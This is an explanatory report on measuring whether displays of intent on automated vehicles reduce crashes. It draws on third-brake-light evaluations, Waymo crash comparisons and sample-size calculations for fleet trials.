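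### Feedback about trust and feedback about results

In the University of Western Australia experiment, *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, a message about misplaced trust that asked people to check the display carefully did not improve accuracy. The more transparent display improved accuracy, sped up decisions, lowered perceived workload, and raised trust and usability ratings, but adding the message to it brought no further benefit. A likely reason is that the message didn't explain what to look for.

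Feedback about results gives people more to learn from because it shows them which advice was wrong. Wischnewski and colleagues found mixed evidence for it, since calibration improved in several studies but feedback had no effect in another. It may work best when it links each error to a condition the supervisor can recognise next time. After a week at sea, the company could show her the plans she wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected, grouped by weather and traffic. If most of the wrong acceptances happened in fog, she would know to be more careful in fog without becoming more suspicious of the system in other conditions.

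## Judging whether accidents fall

To show that a display of intent prevents accidents, researchers would have to compare the collision rates of similar vehicles with and without the display, in ordinary traffic, after people have had time to get used to it. Nearly all the evidence on transparency comes from easier measurements, such as how many errors a supervisor catches in a simulator. A supervisor who catches more errors there should have fewer collisions at sea, but simulator results can't confirm this. The table ranks the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

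| Evidence | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Whether people feel safer and better informed | People can like a display that makes them less careful |
| Simulator behaviour | When people cross, brake or accept a plan | Nobody can get hurt, and there is little else to attend to |
| Near misses | How often people and vehicles come dangerously close | A display can change how many near misses end in a collision |
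| Field trials | Crashes of a fleet on real roads | The signal is new and few other vehicles have it |
| Crash records | Collisions in ordinary traffic | Vehicles with the signal also differ in other ways |

People's opinion of a system can differ from its effect on their behaviour. The navigators found shared routes helpful but broke the collision regulations more often when they had them.

Near misses are useful because they are far more common than collisions, but a display on the car can change how much danger a near miss indicates. Suppose two pedestrians each clear a car's path with 1.5 seconds to spare. One crossed because the display correctly showed that the car was stopping, and she was in less danger than the other, who guessed. Counting them equally would make the display look worse than it is. The same count could make an occasionally wrong display look better than it is, because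 a pedestrian who has stopped watching the car is less likely to jump back in time.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 US crash reports in which only the automated car needed a tow, and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Damage doesn't explain the gap, since the automated car was often standing still when the other vehicle hit it. Operators tow an automated car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage, so counting tows exaggerates how serious these crashes were.

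Individual cases can't replace crash rates. The NTSB could explain how two BlueCruise drivers came to hit stopped cars, and the Air Force can count the pilots Auto-GCAS has saved, but neither kind of evidence shows whether displaying a machine's intent reduces accidents.

### When people use up the added margin

People often change how they act when something makes an activity safer, which researchers call *behavioural adaptation*. Suppose a display lets a pedestrian be sure, two seconds sooner than she could from a car's braking, that the car is yielding. She gains two seconds of safety margin if she sets off when she would have anyway, but if she sets off two seconds earlier, she saves time and her margin stays the same.

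The display can make her less likely to misjudge a moving car without reducing collisions. If it halves that chance but she steps out in front of twice as many moving cars, she will make as many dangerous mistakes as before. If she steps out in front of three times as many, she will make 50% more. With displays in one lane, Ye and colleagues' participants gave up some of their safety margin, waiting less but leaving a smaller gap between themselves and the next car.

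She may still be better off, because she spends less time waiting. But a maker that claims a safety benefit has to show that people keep some of the extra safety margin, and a shorter wait is not evidence that they do.

### The third brake light

The third brake light is the best available test of a signal that tells other road users what a car is doing. It is a red lamp in the centre of the rear, usually above the other two. The United States has required it on new cars since the 1986 model year and on new light trucks since the 1994 model year. In tests, it made drivers behind react about 0.11 seconds sooner, the time a car at 60 mph takes to travel about three metres.

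The third light greatly reduced rear impacts in early trials. According to the magazine TR News (1989), the first trial began in 1975 with 2,100 taxis in the Washington area. Each taxi had one of four arrangements of rear lights, including the ordinary one for comparison. A second trial used 5,400 telephone company cars, and another used New York taxis. In all three, cars with the third light had 34–36% fewer rear impacts than comparison cars. NHTSA rounded this down to 33% when it estimated the benefits of requiring the light.

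The lasting effect was about an eighth of that. Kahane and Hertz (1998) evaluated the light for NHTSA in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps in Passenger Cars*, using ten years of police records from eight states. The table compares their estimates with the earlier ones.

| Source | Period | Reduction in rear impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet trials | Before the requirement | 34–36% |
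| NHTSA's first evaluation | Summer 1986 | 15% |
| NHTSA's second evaluation | 1987 | 11.3% |
| Kahane and Hertz | 1986 | 5.1% |
| Kahane and Hertz | 1987 | 8.5% |
| Kahane and Hertz | 1988 | 7.2% |
| Kahane and Hertz | 1989–95 | 4.3% |

Kahane and Hertz raise the possibility that drivers got used to the light and stopped noticing it. This probably explains part of the decline, since the effect was significantly larger in 1987–88 than in later years. If it were the whole explanation, the effect should have been largest in 1986, when the light was newest. But their estimate for 1986 was lower than for 1987, although the uncertainty ranges for the two years overlap.

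Some of the apparent decline came from the methods. The second evaluation had corrected too strongly for the age of the cars, which made the light seem more effective than it was. The fleet trials relied on participants to report crashes, and the light stood out because hardly any other cars had it. The trials also recorded only about 100 rear impacts on cars with the light, but chance is unlikely to explain why three trials gave almost the same result. As an independent check on the smaller figure, *Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps* (Farmer, 1996) used insurance claims and found 5% fewer rear-end collisions over 1986–91.

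Comparing the wrong cars could have reversed the result. In Florida in 1987, the rate of rear impacts relative to other crashes was 7% lower for 1986 model-year cars than for 1985 cars, but 20% higher than for 1980 cars. Rear impacts become a smaller share of cars' crashes as the cars age, probably because of who drives them and where, so the higher rate came from the age difference and not from the light. Any comparison of new vehicles that have a display with old ones that don't will have the same problem.

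Kahane and Hertz estimated that, even at 4.3% effectiveness, the lights would prevent 92,000 to 137,000 police-reported crashes a year once every car and light truck had one, and would save $655 million in property damage at a cost of $206 million. They found little or no effect on fatal crashes. The light also worked less well at junctions with traffic signals and, more generally, wherever other lights and traffic competed for the driver's attention, which is discouraging for displays meant for busy city streets.

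### Front brake lights and artificial sounds

A brake light on the front of a car would show people ahead that the car is slowing. TU Graz, a technical university in Austria, reports that its researchers reconstructed 200 real accidents at junctions and concluded that such a light would have prevented up to 17% of the collisions. It could also have made up to a quarter of them less severe, according to ZME Science. No manufacturer had fitted the light, so there were no crash records to check the estimate against.

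Reconstructing an accident means keeping everything before it the same and estimating what would have happened if someone had seen the light and reacted. This leaves out drivers who pull out more boldly because they have learned to rely on the light, and the new accidents they might cause. Since the third brake light did much worse in ordinary traffic than in its trials, 17% is better treated as an upper limit than as a forecast.

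Evidence on warning sounds is even less direct. Hybrid and electric cars make little engine noise at low speed, and a 2011 analysis for NHTSA by Wu, Austin and Chen found that the odds of a pedestrian crash were 35% higher for hybrids than for conventional cars. The United States and the European Union now require quiet cars to make an artificial sound at low speed. The higher odds suggest that pedestrians rely on engine noise, although hybrids may also spend more time in cities. To measure how much of the difference the artificial sound removes, researchers would need to compare similar quiet cars with and without it.

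### How far a brake light resembles a display of intent

A brake light shows that a car is already braking, while a display of intent shows what the car plans to do, which can change before the car does it. The closest match to a brake light in the crossing experiments is the Leeds light band that came on one second after the car began to brake. A warning sound is a more distant comparison, since it signals that a car is nearby but not whether it will stop.

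The two signals also prompt opposite responses. A brake light makes a driver slow down, which loses her a few seconds if she didn't need to. A pedestrian who sees that a car will yield may step in front of it, and if the display is false, the car can hit her. Familiarity at worst reduced the third brake light's benefit, but familiarity with a yielding display could lead people to take a risk they would otherwise have avoided.

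Drivers also see the same red brake lights on every make of car and learn their meaning from thousands of examples, while makers of external displays have tried different colours, words and symbols. The brake light's record is therefore a reason to expect a modest lasting benefit from a signal that is simple, standard and almost never false, but it does not show how much harm would result from a display that wrongly invites a pedestrian to cross.

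### Do other drivers hit driverless cars from behind more often?

If driverless cars are hard to predict, the drivers behind them should be among the first to collide with them. Early test reports from California seemed to confirm this, because in most of the crashes another vehicle rear-ended the automated one.

Rear-end crashes can make up a large share of a driverless fleet's crashes, however, without happening often. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared about 50 million driverless miles by the robotaxi company Waymo with human driving in the same areas, excluding motorways. They counted only crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would probably have reported them to the police. In 13 of Waymo's 64 crashes, or 20%, the only other vehicle involved hit the Waymo from behind, compared with 11% for human drivers. But this happened to Waymo's cars 0.26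 times per million miles and to human drivers 0.43 times, so Waymo's rate was 40% lower. Its share was higher because its rate for other kinds of crash was lower than human drivers' by an even larger percentage.

The 40% reduction is uncertain. With only 13 crashes, the data are compatible with anything from a 65% lower rate to a 3% higher one. The paper is also a preprint, and the researchers had to judge how serious each crash was from the companies' descriptions.

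Waymo's own figures cover more miles but don't settle the question. By March 2026 its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 73 front-to-rear crashes with an injury, 48% fewer than the 139 expected from human drivers over the same distance. The comparison extends the method of a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). But the total doesn't separate crashes in which a Waymo hit another vehicle from those in which another vehicle hit a Waymo.

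By a rough calculation, most of the fall in Waymo's front-to-rear crashes (73 against an expected 139) could come from its cars rarely hitting anyone else. Human drivers are the ones hit in about half of their rear-end crashes, so about 70 of the expected 139 would involve another driver hitting the Waymo. In Teoh and colleagues' data, the other driver hit the Waymo in 13 of 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes. If the same proportion applies here, other drivers hit a Waymo in about 63 of the 73 crashes, only about 9% fewer than expected. The same calculation for crashes in which an airbag went off (28 against an expected 48) shows no reduction in how often other drivers hit a Waymo.

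Injury counts also make driverless cars look safer than they are, because nearly half of the Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' sample had nobody in them to injure. Overall, the data give no good reason to think that other drivers rear-end Waymos more often than they rear-end human-driven cars, but the evidence that they do so less often is weaker than the 40% and 48% figures suggest.

### Whether unpredictable braking is to blame

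The evidence on braking is limited. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes 14 actual and two simulated rear-end collisions from the company's earlier driving. In all but one of the 16, the other vehicle hit the Waymo. In eight of the actual collisions, the Waymo had stopped for a traffic control or was slowing gradually. Those eight are inconsistent with braking without warning, though the company itself described the braking as gradual.

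Jang's newer analysis, which has also not yet been peer reviewed, covers all US operators. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them, whereas for human drivers the two numbers are equal. The ratio could be low because driverless cars seldom hit others, because others often hit them, or both.

To see whether abrupt braking was inflating the second number, Jang checked how many cars were stationary when they were hit. Among cars hit from behind, 52% of driverless cars were stationary, compared with 65% of human-driven cars. Jang found no sign of inflation in these figures, but they are a poor test because a stationary car may have stopped gently or braked hard a second earlier. Driverless cars were also more often still moving when hit, as one would expect if some had braked unexpectedly.

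Operators could answer the question from their own logs by comparing how hard their cars braked in the few seconds before each of these crashes with how hard they braked on similar occasions when nobody hit them. If hard braking without an obvious cause was much more common before the crashes, a signal to the driver behind might help, although smoother braking would be a more direct remedy.

None of these analyses separates vehicles that have an external interface from vehicles that don't, so they can't show whether the interfaces prevent crashes.

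### How many crashes a proper test needs

Suppose an operator fits displays to half of its fleet and wants to know whether they reduce crashes by 20%. Both halves drive the same distance. The operator wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, using the usual 5% two-sided test. If *r* is the crash rate with displays divided by the rate without them, the number of crashes it should expect in the half without displays is about:

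(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With *r* at 0.8, the half without displays would need about 353 crashes, and the half with displays would have about 282. The driving distance needed to record that many crashes depends on which crashes the operator counts.

| Crashes counted | Rate per million miles | Miles needed in each half |
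|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes, Waymo's rate | 1.28 | 276 million |
| Another vehicle hits the car from behind, Waymo's rate | 0.26 | 1.4 billion |
| Crashes with pedestrians, human drivers' rate | 0.084 | 4.2 billion |
| Crashes that injure pedestrians, Waymo's rate | 0.027 | 13 billion |

The first three rates come from Teoh and colleagues, and the last from the six crashes with injured pedestrians that Waymo reports up to March 2026. At this last rate, each half of the fleet would have to drive about 59 times as far as all of Waymo's driverless cars had driven by then.

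Counting every crash doesn't work for judging a display aimed at pedestrians, because only about 2% of human drivers' crashes in Teoh and colleagues' data involved a pedestrian. Cutting pedestrian crashes by 20% would cut the total by about 0.4%, and detecting such a small change would take more than 900,000 crashes in each half.

Smaller effects take far more crashes to detect. To detect a fall of 4.3%, the lasting effect of the third brake light, the operator would need about 8,300 relevant crashes in the half without displays. Kahane and Hertz could measure that effect because the eight states they studied recorded about 300,000 rear impacts a year. Detecting the 35% fall seen in the fleet trials would have taken only about 106 crashes in the half without displays.

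An operator can't wait for billions of miles of driving, but counting near misses could shorten the test. If serious conflicts with pedestrians were 100 times as common as crashes, each half would need 42 million miles instead of 4.2 billion. The operator would then have to check, for instance by reviewing recordings, that conflicts were no more likely to end in a collision when the car had a display than when it didn't.

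Software can switch displays on and off, so an operator could also choose at random which cars use them. That would avoid the difference in vehicle age that nearly distorted the results of the brake light studies. However, pedestrians who get used to lit displays may treat an unlit car differently, waiting longer in front of it or failing to notice that it has no signal. The unlit cars would then no longer show how people behaved before displays existed. Choosing whole cities at random would reduce this problem, but cities differ in their streets and traffic, so the test would need even more miles.
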